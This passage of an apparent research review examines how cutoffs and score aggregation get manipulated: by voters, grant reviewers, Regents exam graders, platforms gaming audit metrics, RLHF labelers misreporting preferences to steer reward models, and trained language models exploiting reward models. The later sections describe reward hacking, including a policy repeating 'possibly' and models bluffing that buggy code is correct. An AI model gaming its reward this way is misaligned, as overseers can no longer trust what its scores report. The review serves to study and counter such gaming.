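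Yoshimura also describes a rule that has few manipulable cases but that voters need little knowledge to manipulate. The group keeps the status quo unless everybody names the same alternative. Among rules that use only first choices, treat voters alike and allow every alternative to win, this one has the fewest manipulable cases when voters outnumber alternatives. But if a voter sees one colleague name an alternative that she prefers to the status quo but that isn't her favorite, she knows her favorite can no longer win, so she can name her colleague's choice without any risk.

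In elections for larger committees, a manipulator may need to know only a small share of the ballots. In *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Sinay and Gonen (2026) study a rule that counts a voter's first successful candidate fully, her second as a half, her third as a third, and so on. A voter can gain more weight in the contest for the last seat by leaving out a candidate who is certain to win. With 100 voters and ten seats, knowing ten ballots can be enough to make this safe, but knowing eight never is. Flatter weights raise the number of known ballots that makes it safe to 25, but they guarantee a representative only to groups five times as large.

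### Whether large numbers help

On a large panel, one evaluator barely moves the average. In *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*, Peters, Ehlers and Storcken (2004) prove a more general result for rules that treat all voters alike: the most anyone can gain by misreporting becomes small in large groups if and only if each voter's influence on the result shrinks to zero. With at least five voters, averaging is the only such rule that respects unanimity and needs as few voters as possible to keep the gain within a given limit.

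The result assumes that a voter's satisfaction changes by at most some fixed amount L for each point the average moves. On a scale from 0 to M, one voter among n can move the average by at most M/n, so she can gain at most L × M/n. With 1,000 voters and a scale from 0 to 10, that is one hundredth of L.

A cutoff breaks this assumption. When the average goes from 5.99 to 6.00, a supporter gets everything she wanted, and no value of L is large enough to bound a jump over an arbitrarily small distance. A larger panel can reduce her chance of being decisive, but if she is decisive, she gains as much on a panel of 10,000 as on a panel of three.

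The chance that one reviewer can change the outcome shrinks as the panel grows, at a rate that depends on how close the other reviewers' mean score is to the cutoff. Suppose their scores are independent, with a mean of exactly 6 and a standard deviation of 2. With a cutoff of 6, she can change the outcome about 20% of the time on a panel of 100 and about 2% of the time on a panel of 10,000. Her chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of reviewers, so it falls more slowly than her influence on the average. If the mean is 7 instead, her chance on a panel of 100 is on the order of one in a million.

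So the large-numbers result carries over only in a weaker form. Supporters are still tempted to report 10, because doing so can't hurt them, however unlikely it is to change the outcome. The result also covers only one person misreporting at a time. If a tenth of the panel each add three points, the average rises by 0.3 whether the panel has ten members or 10,000.

### Traces in the scores

When people know exactly how many points they need, manipulation can show up in the records as too few scores just below the cutoff and too many at or just above it.

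*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) proposes a statistical test for manipulation in studies that compare people just above and just below a cutoff to measure the effect of passing. McCrary imagines a doctor who randomly assigns patients to two waiting rooms and plans to give a drug only to those in room A. If patients find out, some will move to room A, and it will become crowded.

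The test begins with a histogram of the scores in which no bar straddles the cutoff. The analyst then smooths the bars on each side separately, giving the most weight to those nearest the cutoff, and estimates the height of each side at the cutoff. The test statistic is the difference between the logarithms of the two heights, which should be close to zero if there is no break. A value of 0.5 means scores are about 1.65 times as dense just above the cutoff as just below.

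McCrary applied the test to elections to the US House of Representatives and found no break at 50% of the vote, as one would expect when no one can control the exact result. He found strong evidence of a break in votes on bills inside the House. Members vote publicly and deal with one another repeatedly, so they can make credible bargains about how to vote.

### The New York Regents exams

New York's high school students take state exams called the Regents, which teachers at their own schools graded until recently. Scores run from 0 to 100, with important pass marks at 55 and 65. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) examined about 1.6 million core-subject exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010.

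Researchers estimated what the distribution of exam scores would have looked like without manipulation by fitting a smooth curve to the scores that weren't near the pass marks. They then counted the scores missing below each mark and the extra ones at or just above it. Teachers had inflated about 44% of the scores near the pass marks, or 6% of all the exams.

The extra scores seem hard to explain as corrections of honest mistakes, even though schools had to regrade math and science exams that scored between 60 and 64. In those subjects, the extra scores were almost all exactly at 55 and 65. In English, where one more essay point usually adds four points to the final score, they were spread over the few scores that such a step could reach. City tests for younger students, which the state graded centrally, showed no break at their cutoffs.

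Dee and colleagues found little sign that teachers inflated scores for their own benefit. Inflation was already common before the city and federal governments began judging schools by exam results. Schools in an experiment that tied pay to exam scores inflated 41% of near-cutoff scores, compared with 44% at the comparison schools. The researchers think that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of barely failing. But among students near a cutoff, those with poor behavior records were less likely to get the extra points.

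Newspapers exposed the practice in February 2011. That May the state banned schools from regrading exams, and some schools then joined a trial of central grading before it became universal. The table shows the share of scores just below 65 that teachers inflated in each June's exams.

| Year | Grading rules | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Local, second grading allowed | 73% | 62% |
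| 2011 | Local, second grading banned | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central grading in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Central grading everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The 2012 row is the best evidence that central grading mattered, because both groups worked under the same ban and only one changed its graders. The 0.4% figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dee and colleagues caution that they never observed central grading without the ban, so they can't say whether central grading alone would have been enough.

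The reforms also allowed the researchers to estimate how score inflation had affected students. The researchers compared the change in outcomes for students who scored near the pass mark with the change for students who scored higher. Having a score inflated raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points.

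Retakes help explain the second effect. After the reforms, more students near the cutoff failed, and most of them retook the exam. Their chance of eventually scoring at least 70 rose by almost 10 percentage points. A teacher who raised a student's score to the cutoff could therefore keep him from dropping out, or let him skip the extra study he needed for harder courses.

### What a break in the scores can't show

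A break doesn't identify which scores are false. An exam score of exactly 65 may be genuine, and the 44% estimate describes the group as a whole.

Scores can be manipulated even when their distribution is smooth at the cutoff. McCrary gives the example of teachers who choose which students go to summer school. They fail some students who barely passed but would benefit from summer school, and pass an equal number who barely failed but would not benefit. The changes cancel out, so the test doesn't detect the manipulation. The Regents method can't detect leniency that affects all scores smoothly, because it measures only the additional inflation near a cutoff.

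On a grant panel, the test may miss the most common kind of exaggeration. The Regents teachers could see a student's total and add just enough to pass, but a reviewer who reports 10 to be safe can push the average well above the cutoff. Many such reviewers would shift and spread the averages without piling them up at the cutoff of 6. The single-evaluator check would still flag these decisions as ones a single reviewer could have flipped.

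Researchers disagree more about what a break in the density of scores at the cutoff implies than about whether it exists. McCrary notes that if teachers gave bonus points at random to students who had barely failed, the density would jump, but comparing students on either side of the cutoff could still be valid. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) sets out the additional assumption under which the density test can detect manipulation that invalidates such comparisons.

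Coarse scores are also harder to test, because the usual tests assume a nearly continuous scale. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) warns that these tests can perform poorly when scores are discrete, and proposes a test for that case. Panels that grade in whole numbers have this problem. If a panel keeps only its verdicts and not the scores, it can't run any of these tests. Discarding scores is also a problem for developers who audit reward models.

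### When the audited party games the metric

Audits can also use cutoffs. Regulators in Britain and the European Union increasingly use numerical measures to judge whether online platforms protect children from harmful content. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model an auditor who gives each item a harm score from 0 to 1, averages the scores over everything the platform recommends, and approves the platform if the average does not exceed a cutoff. This is an average-then-cut rule, and the platform controls which scores are averaged because it chooses what to recommend.

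Scores can be manipulated because the same content can come in several versions. A platform can change a caption or thumbnail, or paraphrase the text, and an automated detector may score the new version much lower. Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with four sentences that express hatred of women using different verbs, taken from a public test set for hate speech detectors. A platform that shows whichever version scores lowest improves its result without reducing anyone's exposure to hatred.

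In one artificial example, a harmful item has a version that scores only 0.10. If the cutoff is 0.20, a platform could recommend only that version and pass easily, even though everything it showed was harmful.

Their remedy is to group versions with the same meaning and give every version the highest score in its group. The platform then gains nothing by switching versions, so the auditor doesn't need penalties to discourage it. Burnat and Davidson prove that this raises scores the least of all repairs that give each group a single score and never lower any item's score. However, a harmless item also gets a high score if the detector wrongly reacts to even one of its versions.

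The repair also lets the auditor calculate the largest share of recommendations that could be harmful. In the example, every harmful group now scores at least 0.85. If a share H of recommendations is harmful, those recommendations alone contribute at least 0.85 × H to the average. A platform that passes the 0.20 cutoff can therefore have at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, harmful recommendations. Without the repair, the lowest harmful score is 0.10, and the same calculation gives a useless limit of 200%.

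If some items are in the wrong group or have the wrong label, the auditor must add an allowance for error to this limit. An allowance of 5 percentage points would raise it to 28.5%. Burnat and Davidson stress that the allowance must cover the worst case, not the average rate at which human labelers disagree, because a platform could concentrate its recommendations on the disputed items. In a long chain of similar versions, each step may preserve the meaning while the two ends no longer match, so Burnat and Davidson recommend publishing the length of the longest chain and the weakest link in each group.

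Burnat and Davidson tested the method on artificial catalogs, not on a working platform. Their guarantee leaves out sampling error, new kinds of rewriting that the published rules don't cover, and the platform's attempts to influence those rules before the audit.

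## Labelers who misreport to steer a reward model

Labelers who help train a language model usually see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model on many of these choices. A labeler who wants the finished language model to behave in a certain way can try to steer it by misreporting which responses they prefer.

### From choices to behavior

Developers call the standard procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It has four steps:

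1. A model writes two or more responses to each prompt.
2. Labelers choose the response they prefer from each pair.
3. Developers pool the choices and fit a reward model, which gives every response a score.
4. They train the policy to write responses with high scores.

The third step usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that a labeler chooses response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

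probability of choosing A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation, inferring scores from choices. If six of ten labelers choose A, that pair on its own implies a lead of 0.41 points. If one of the six switches to B, the lead disappears. A labeler affects the final behavior only through such choices, because she doesn't pick the prompts or write the responses. But a choice can affect more than one pair, because the reward model uses what it learned from that pair to score similar responses.

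Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that with unlimited data on random pairs, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the average share of choices it wins against the others. Labelers can therefore gain by misreporting, as voters can in a Borda election.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of labelers steering a reward model by misreporting their preferences. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Across all pairs, red wins 7 choices, blue 6 and green 2, so training favors red. Suppose two of the blue supporters pretend to prefer green to red, but report their choices involving blue truthfully. Red then falls to 5, green rises to 4, and blue comes first with 6.

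### One labeler against the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who each have their own aims. Each labeler gives a weight to every feature of a response, such as detail or warmth, and values the response at the weighted sum of its features. An honest labeler chooses between two responses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that her true weights imply, and a strategic one chooses as if she had other weights. Labelers care about the trained policy, while the developers want the policy with the highest average value across all labelers.

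Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two newer methods that account for differences between labelers are not strategyproof. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, looks for the policy with the highest total value after allowing for estimation error. Suppose response A has 0.5 units each of detail and warmth, and response B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. One labeler gives detail a weight of 1 and ignores warmth, and another does the reverse. A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the method chooses A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth, giving it a weight of −1, A's apparent total falls to 0.5. The method then chooses B, which is worth 0.75 to her, compared with 0.5 for A.

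The second method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the value for whoever is worst off. Under this method, a labeler can gain by making her less preferred response seem worthless to her.

A single strategic labeler can also destroy almost all the value for everyone else. Suppose ten labelers each give helpfulness a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about humor. Response A has 10 units of helpfulness, so its total value across the labelers is 100. Response B has 0.1 units of humor and slightly more than 10 units of formality, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims to give formality the maximum weight of 10, B's apparent total rises just above 100, and the method chooses B even though its true total is 0.1. She makes this claim by choosing the more formal response almost every time, because consistent choices imply a strong preference under the Bradley–Terry model.

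The example follows the proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues. The lie depends on the others having mild preferences. If the ten had also given helpfulness the maximum weight, A's total would have been 1,000 and the lie would have failed.

### The cost of strategyproofness

Making the method fully strategyproof can be just as damaging. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total value. They translate elections into training problems, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. It implies that a strategyproof method that doesn't use randomness must either always follow one labeler's preferences or never choose among more than two responses.

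Suppose the method chooses whichever option the first of ten labelers prefers. She values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine each value A at 0 and B at 1. The method chooses A, for a total value of 1, although B would have given 9.99. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because the loss remains even when the developers know everyone's weights exactly.

To escape this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the policy can adjust each feature independently. Their method, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, estimates each labeler's weights from her choices and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the data. (An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the observed choices most probable.)

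If the weights are known exactly, the best policy has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters, so with an odd number of labelers the method in effect takes a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. This is cut-then-count with a cutoff of zero, and a labeler gains nothing by exaggerating a weight. In the example with eleven labelers, the median weight on formality is 0 whatever the eleventh labeler reports.

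The protection can fail when features come in fixed bundles. The earlier choice was between A, with 0.5 units each of detail and warmth, and B, with 0.75 units of detail. Three labelers honestly report detail weights of 2, 1 and 1, and warmth weights of 0.6, 0 and 1. The medians are 1 and 0.6, which make A worth 0.8 and B worth 0.75, so A wins. But the first labeler values A at 1.3 and B at 1.5. If she reports a warmth weight of 0, the median warmth weight falls to 0, A's value falls to 0.5, and B wins. Real responses often bundle features, since a more detailed answer is usually longer.

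Even with independent features, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimation error can change the sign of a median near zero. The most a labeler can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs she judges, so judging four times as many pairs halves the bound. The factor κ is smaller when her pairs give good information about every policy that could result, not just the best one, because a lie could lead to any of the others.

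The method also loses some average value. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound this loss at roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring coverage and logarithmic factors. The second term comes from estimation error. If the number of labelers (k) doubles, the number of pairs each one judges (n) must quadruple to keep this term constant, so the total number of labels increases eightfold.

The first term comes from using the median when the goal is the average, and it is supposed to shrink as more labelers join. That happens only if the median and the average converge, and they don't when preferences are lopsided. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If 80% of labelers give this information a weight of −1 and 20% give it a weight of 10, the average is 1.2. The median stays at −1 however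 many labelers there are, so the chatbot leaves the information out.

### Direction and intensity

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies the standard method of pooling all the labelers' choices. It proves that the trained model gives each person the same expected value as a lottery that picks a random labeler for each pair of options and copies her choice. The result assumes that people's values depend linearly on known features and that the model faces the same mix of pairs in use as in training.

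Suppose ten labelers have equal weight and each always chooses the response she prefers. Each then controls a tenth of the probability that one response in a pair is chosen over the other. If she chooses the response she likes less, she moves that tenth in the wrong direction, so honesty is best for her whatever the others do. When labels show only which response is preferred, pooled training therefore approaches a strategyproof vote on each pair.

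Labelers can again manipulate the result when how often they choose a response also shows how strongly they prefer it. A labeler who prefers the first response by one point chooses it 73% of the time if she follows the Bradley–Terry model honestly. If she chooses it every time, its probability in the lottery rises by 2.7 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that she always benefits from overstating all her preferences in proportion. Overstating them further helps her even more, so she has no best report.

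The model treats a labeler as exaggerating if she always picks the response she likes better, though few people would call that lying. If every labeler does this, the labels record only how many people prefer each response, not how strongly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the difference between the two procedures shrinks exponentially as labelers become more decisive, but it can remain large if some labelers are nearly indifferent between the responses in some pairs.

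When labelers exaggerate their preferences as much as the scale allows, averaging their ratings amounts to counting votes. The same happens on a grant panel when reviewers exaggerate their scores. Asking labelers only which response they prefer leaves them no intensity to exaggerate, much like turning each reviewer's score into a yes or no before combining them.

A panel with a quota either accepts or rejects, so one vote usually changes nothing. But in the lottery, every vote slightly changes a response's chance of being chosen, because a response that 70% of labelers prefer has a 70% chance.

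A more serious difference is that the strategyproof result applies to a model that chooses between two responses at a time, whereas developers train a policy to find high-scoring responses among many. In the earlier example, blue supporters pretended to prefer green to red. If the model faces random pairs of colors, their lie makes it choose green more often and red less often, which they dislike because they actually prefer red to green. If the model always gives the highest-scoring color, green has no chance of winning, and the lie gets them blue. So the harder developers push the policy toward the highest score, the more labeling resembles a Borda election instead of a series of separate votes.

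Ignoring how strongly labelers hold their preferences can also lose value. When every labeler has the same weight on all pairs, the vote is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen labeler decide everything. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can lose almost all the achievable value in the worst case, but they found only limited losses in four sets of real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and language model responses. These calculations measure the loss caused by the rule and don't show whether anyone misreported.

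### What labelers know, want and control

Some lies require much more knowledge than others. A labeler can overstate her preferences just by choosing consistently. To gain by ranking red last, she must know that red is blue's main rival and that green is far behind. The lie about formality requires knowing how the developers combine the weights and which features the other labelers ignore.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Developers may accidentally teach them this rule. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that one video about the system in training significantly changed labelers' preferences, and recommends showing labelers how the current policy behaves, which can correct mistaken beliefs about what the system can do. The paper adds that repeating this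 during training may show labelers how their choices influence the policy, which they would need to know to misreport strategically.

To have a reason to steer a model, labelers must also care about the result. A contractor who never uses the model may be more tempted to rush than to steer. Ordinary users have more at stake, and developers have less control over them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts and test questions aren't feasible with anonymous users. It proposes showing them responses from two models, one known to be better, and judging the quality of their labels by which responses they prefer. This could expose careless users, but a partisan could pass by answering honestly on every topic except the one she cares about.

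Another option is to pay labelers for truthful answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to schemes that do this even when nobody can check the answers directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and a payment would also have to exceed what the labeler gains by steering the model.

A labeler's influence depends most on how many people label the same pair of responses. The dataset of language model responses used by Wojtowicz and colleagues has 2,387 annotators, so with equal weights each would have about 0.04% of the influence. But if only five people label a pair, each has 20% of the influence on that pair, and labelers who coordinate can combine their shares.

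### Evidence of strategic labeling

Siththaranjan, Kleine Buening, Wojtowicz and their colleagues show that labelers could gain by misreporting, but none reports finding labelers who did so in real preference data.

The closest evidence comes from a different task. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) asked people to accept or reject proposed splits of small sums of money. WashU, the researchers' university, reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each. Participants who thought they were training an AI were more likely to reject unfair splits, even when it cost them money. So people do change their behavior to influence what an AI learns. But the change persisted after they heard their decisions no longer trained anything, which looks more like habit than strategy. They also weren't comparing responses or competing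 with other labelers for control of a model.

Labels can also be skewed when no labeler is trying to steer the reward model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that less consistent annotators rated content as less harmful. The researchers repeatedly sampled five annotators per prompt, converted each rating to a yes or no using a cutoff of 50 out of 100, and took the majority vote. Compared with sampling from all annotators, sampling only from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and sampling only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. A systematic skew in the labels is therefore weak evidence that labelers are misreporting strategically. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) suggests that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategic labelers.

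## How a trained model exploits a fixed cutoff

A language model can come to exploit a fixed cutoff without intending to or knowing that the cutoff exists. Training reinforces whatever passes, so high-scoring responses become more likely, including bad ones. A job applicant who games a cutoff, by contrast, knows where it is and decides whether reaching it is worth the effort.

### Where cutoffs enter training

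Developers can sample many responses, keep those that meet a score cutoff, and train the model to imitate them. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method that keeps a set number of responses. A large model wrote eight answers to each of 4,500 health questions, and an automated judge scored them. The researchers trained copies of a smaller model on the four best answers, the four worst, or four at random, then trained every copy further with the judge's scores as rewards. After 300 steps of this reward training, the copies that started from the best answers scored about the same as those that started from the worst.

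Cutoffs are also used in *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, marks as met or not met. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. One question in the study is about relieving neck strain from looking at a phone. Its rubric includes 9 points for direct advice on symptoms and posture, 6 for advice to text less, and −5 for failing to say when to seek professional help. If these three were the whole rubric, a response that gave both kinds of advice but didn't say when to seek help would get (9 + 6 − 5)/15 = 0.67. This resembles cut-then-count with weighted votes, except that training uses the total as a reward instead of comparing it with a quota.

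In the simplest case, the reward is B for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. Programs that check math answers or run tests on code usually give rewards of this kind. Developers can also create such rewards by applying a cutoff to a reward model's scores.

### How training changes the odds

Developers usually penalize the policy for moving away from the base policy, because a policy trained on reward alone can produce text that scores well but reads badly. For a given prompt, let q be the probability that the base policy gives to a response, p its probability after training, and r its reward. The usual penalty is b times the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(p/q) over the new policy's responses, and b sets the penalty's strength. Developers train the policy to maximize the average of r minus the penalty.

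Consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. This changes the average reward in proportion to the difference between their rewards, and the penalty in proportion to b times the difference between their values of log(p/q). At the best policy, no such move can help, so r − b × log(p/q) must be the same for every response. Solving for p gives

p = q × exp(r/b) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Training therefore multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/b) and rescales, which is called an *exponential tilt*.

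With a reward of 0 or B, every accepted response gets the same factor, exp(B/b), and every rejected one gets a factor of 1. The odds of acceptance rise by a factor of exp(B/b), while the proportions among accepted responses stay the same. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the base policy answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. If b is 1 and the reward is 0 for the left-leaning response and 3 for the neutral one, the odds of a neutral response rise by a factor of exp(3), or about 20, from 1:9 to about 20:9. The probability of the neutral response becomes 69%, and that of the left-leaning one 31%.

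In the example, the user values the responses at 1 and 2. If the developers had used these true values as rewards, the neutral response would have reached a probability of only 0.23. Exaggerating the rewards offsets the base policy's bias and raises the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69. A grant reviewer similarly exaggerates scores to outweigh colleagues who pull the average the other way. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that a cutoff chosen separately for each prompt serves the user best among rewards between 0 and B.

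The example has only one acceptable response, so it can't show what happens when there are several. Suppose a prompt has a poor response that scores 4, a good one that scores 8, and a flawed one that the reward model overrates at 10. The table compares a reward of 3 for any score of at least 6 with a reward equal to the score.

| Response | Base policy | Cutoff, b = 1 | Cutoff, b = 0.5 | Raw scores, b = 1 | Raw scores, b = 0.5 |
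|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (4) | 60% | 7% | 0.4% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Good (8) | 30% | 70% | 75% | 29% | 5% |
| Flawed (10) | 10% | 23% | 25% | 70% | 95% |

Under the cutoff, the good response stays three times as likely as the flawed one, however weak the penalty is. Training on raw scores instead multiplies the odds of the flawed response against the good one by exp(2/b), where b is the strength of the penalty. That factor is about 7 when b is 1 and about 55 when b is 0.5. As the penalty weakens, raw scores keep shifting the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, whether or not those scores are right.

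*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect when developers sample several responses and use their scores to choose one. As the selection becomes stricter, true quality can rise and then fall while the scores keep rising. The researchers compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They prove that true quality changes direction at most once for a broad class of selection methods.

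In the formula, a reward of 0 or B can't produce this rise and fall. Training doesn't change the average quality within the accepted responses or within the rejected ones; both stay as they were in the base policy. Weakening the penalty only moves probability from rejected responses to accepted ones, so if the accepted ones are better on average, overall quality keeps rising. In the table, the probability of the good response keeps rising toward 75% as the penalty weakens.

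### Where the argument stops

The cutoff stops flawed responses from overtaking good ones that also pass, but it still rewards the flawed ones. In the example, the flawed response's probability rose from 10% to 23%. The outcome depends on how often the base policy produces each kind of passing response. Suppose that in 1,000 tries at a hard question, it gives one good answer and nine flawed ones that pass. With a weak enough penalty, the trained policy gives flawed answers that pass almost 90% of the time. A higher cutoff would help only if those flawed answers score lower than the good ones.

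The formula also describes an ideal policy that developers can't compute exactly. As Khalaf and colleagues explain, choosing even the next word would require summing over every possible continuation. Developers instead sample a few responses and adjust parameters that all responses share. A good response that never appears in the samples gets no direct reinforcement, and an adjustment that favors one response also favors others like it. Training can therefore change the proportions among accepted responses.

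The penalty may also be too weak for the formula to be informative. By default, Wang, Shi and colleagues set b to 0.001 and give a perfect response a reward of 1. Taken literally, the formula implies that training multiplies the odds of a perfect response relative to one that earns no credit by exp(1,000). The number and size of the training steps probably limit the policy's changes more than the penalty does.

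In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found a way that training on one kind of prompt affects another. They trained two small models to judge whether Python functions were correct. A model that answered "buggy" was rewarded only if it gave an input on which the function failed. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward without any check, so a model that bluffed by giving this answer for a buggy function was always rewarded.

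When trying to show a bug earned three times as much reward on average as bluffing, the two models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct. When it earned twice as much, they recognized correct functions about as often as before training. The lower rates at three times the reward are unexpected, because the formula treats every prompt separately and correct functions have no failing inputs to find, so a larger reward for finding bugs shouldn't change a model's answers about correct functions.

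### Grouping similar scores

A reward model can separate good responses from bad ones and still lead training to favor some good responses over others. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model *oversensitive* if it gives different scores to equally good responses. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −15.4 to Juan Sebastián Cabal, who won the men's doubles. Both answers are correct, but training on the raw scores would push a policy strongly toward Djokovic.

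Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures to replace a single accuracy figure:

- *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two responses gets the higher score.
- *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good responses get the same score.

In practice, both measures count scores within a small tolerance as tied. A reward model that gives every response the same score has perfect specificity but no discriminative ability.

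Under favorable conditions, a cutoff can do perfectly on both measures. Suppose good responses score around 1, bad ones score around 0, and the reward model's errors are always smaller than 0.5. Every good response then outscores every bad one, but two good responses rarely get exactly the same score. A cutoff of 0.5 gives all the good responses one reward and all the bad responses another. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that if the errors are spread evenly, the average of the two measures never exceeds 5/6 for raw scores, whatever the tolerance.

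This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are small. In the Wimbledon example, Cabal's doubles partner Robert Farah got −19.3, while Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8, so any cutoff that accepts Farah also accepts Sock.

In practice, Viswanathan and colleagues group responses with similar scores instead of using a single cutoff. Their method, *reward clustering*, estimates each score's uncertainty by running the reward model four times, each time with a random 2% of its internal units switched off. It then calculates the probability that two responses' scores differ by less than a chosen amount, and puts responses in the same group only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the group. The groups get whole-number rewards in order of their average scores, so a prompt can have several levels of reward, and the boundaries between levels depend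 on which responses the policy produced.

The researchers tested the method with four reward models on prompts that have several correct answers. The table lists discriminative ability, then specificity, both in percent.

| Reward model | Raw scores | Cutoff at the median | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
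| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

Clustering raised specificity for every reward model but lowered discriminative ability, slightly for the two Skywork models and more for the others. The median cutoff lowered discriminative ability by about 30 points. It splits the responses roughly in half however many are correct, so this result is weak evidence of how a well-chosen fixed cutoff would perform.

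A controlled experiment tested whether clustering also prevents exploitation. The researchers trained reward models on comparisons that mostly favored following instructions, but 10% or 20% of the comparisons favored hedging with words such as "possibly". Policies trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions, then worse. In the 20% version, one policy answered a riddle whose solution was a casino by repeating "possibly". With clustered rewards, the policy settled on a sensible answer and hedged much less. Another remedy, clipping the most extreme scores, worked in the 10% version but failed badly in the 20% version.

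The researchers also trained a language model with each of the four existing reward models at two penalty strengths, and evaluated it on three tests of math and instruction following. Clustering did better than raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons. The other 14 showed no clear difference, though in some of them the averages were far apart. On one math test with Skywork V2, the average was 51.6 with raw scores and 33.4 with clustering because one of the three clustered runs failed. That failure also made the results too variable to count as a clear loss. All the runs used the same base model and training algorithm, so the results may not carry over to other models or algorithms.

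### What graded scores add

Graded scores help when they reflect real differences in quality. In the example with three responses, the cutoff did better because the score of 10 was a mistake. If that response really were the best, raw scores would raise its probability to 70% when b is 1, while the cutoff would raise it only to 23%. Graded scores can also reward partial progress, whereas a reward of 0 or B gives a policy nothing to learn from until it produces a response that passes.

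Wang, Lin and colleagues, whose proof favors a cutoff, replace it in practice with a gradual version. They warn that under a strict cutoff a tiny change in score can flip the reward, and that many different responses get exactly the same reward. Their soft version is

reward = B / (1 + exp(−α × margin))

where the margin is the score minus the cutoff and α controls how steep the change is. With a cutoff of 6 and an α of 1, scores of 5.9 and 6.1 earn 0.475B and 0.525B instead of 0 and B. Scores of 8 and 10 earn 0.88B and 0.98B, so high scores still differ, but only slightly. In the three-response example, the flawed response's odds against the good one would rise by a factor of 1.35 when b is 1, compared with about 7 under raw scores.

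The soft cutoff also did better than capping high scores. Wang, Lin and colleagues used reward models to steer language models as they generated text, without retraining them. In one test, responses averaged 2.95 without steering, 3.10 with raw scores, 2.96 with capped scores and 3.37 with the soft cutoff. With another steering method, capping helped slightly, but the soft cutoff again did best.

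These averages come from the same reward model that guided the responses, so they could reflect exploitation as well as quality. The researchers therefore also used GPT-4 to compare responses. It rated those from the soft cutoff at least as good as those from raw scores in about 67% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so it is weaker evidence than a 67% win rate.

### Claims that pass for answers

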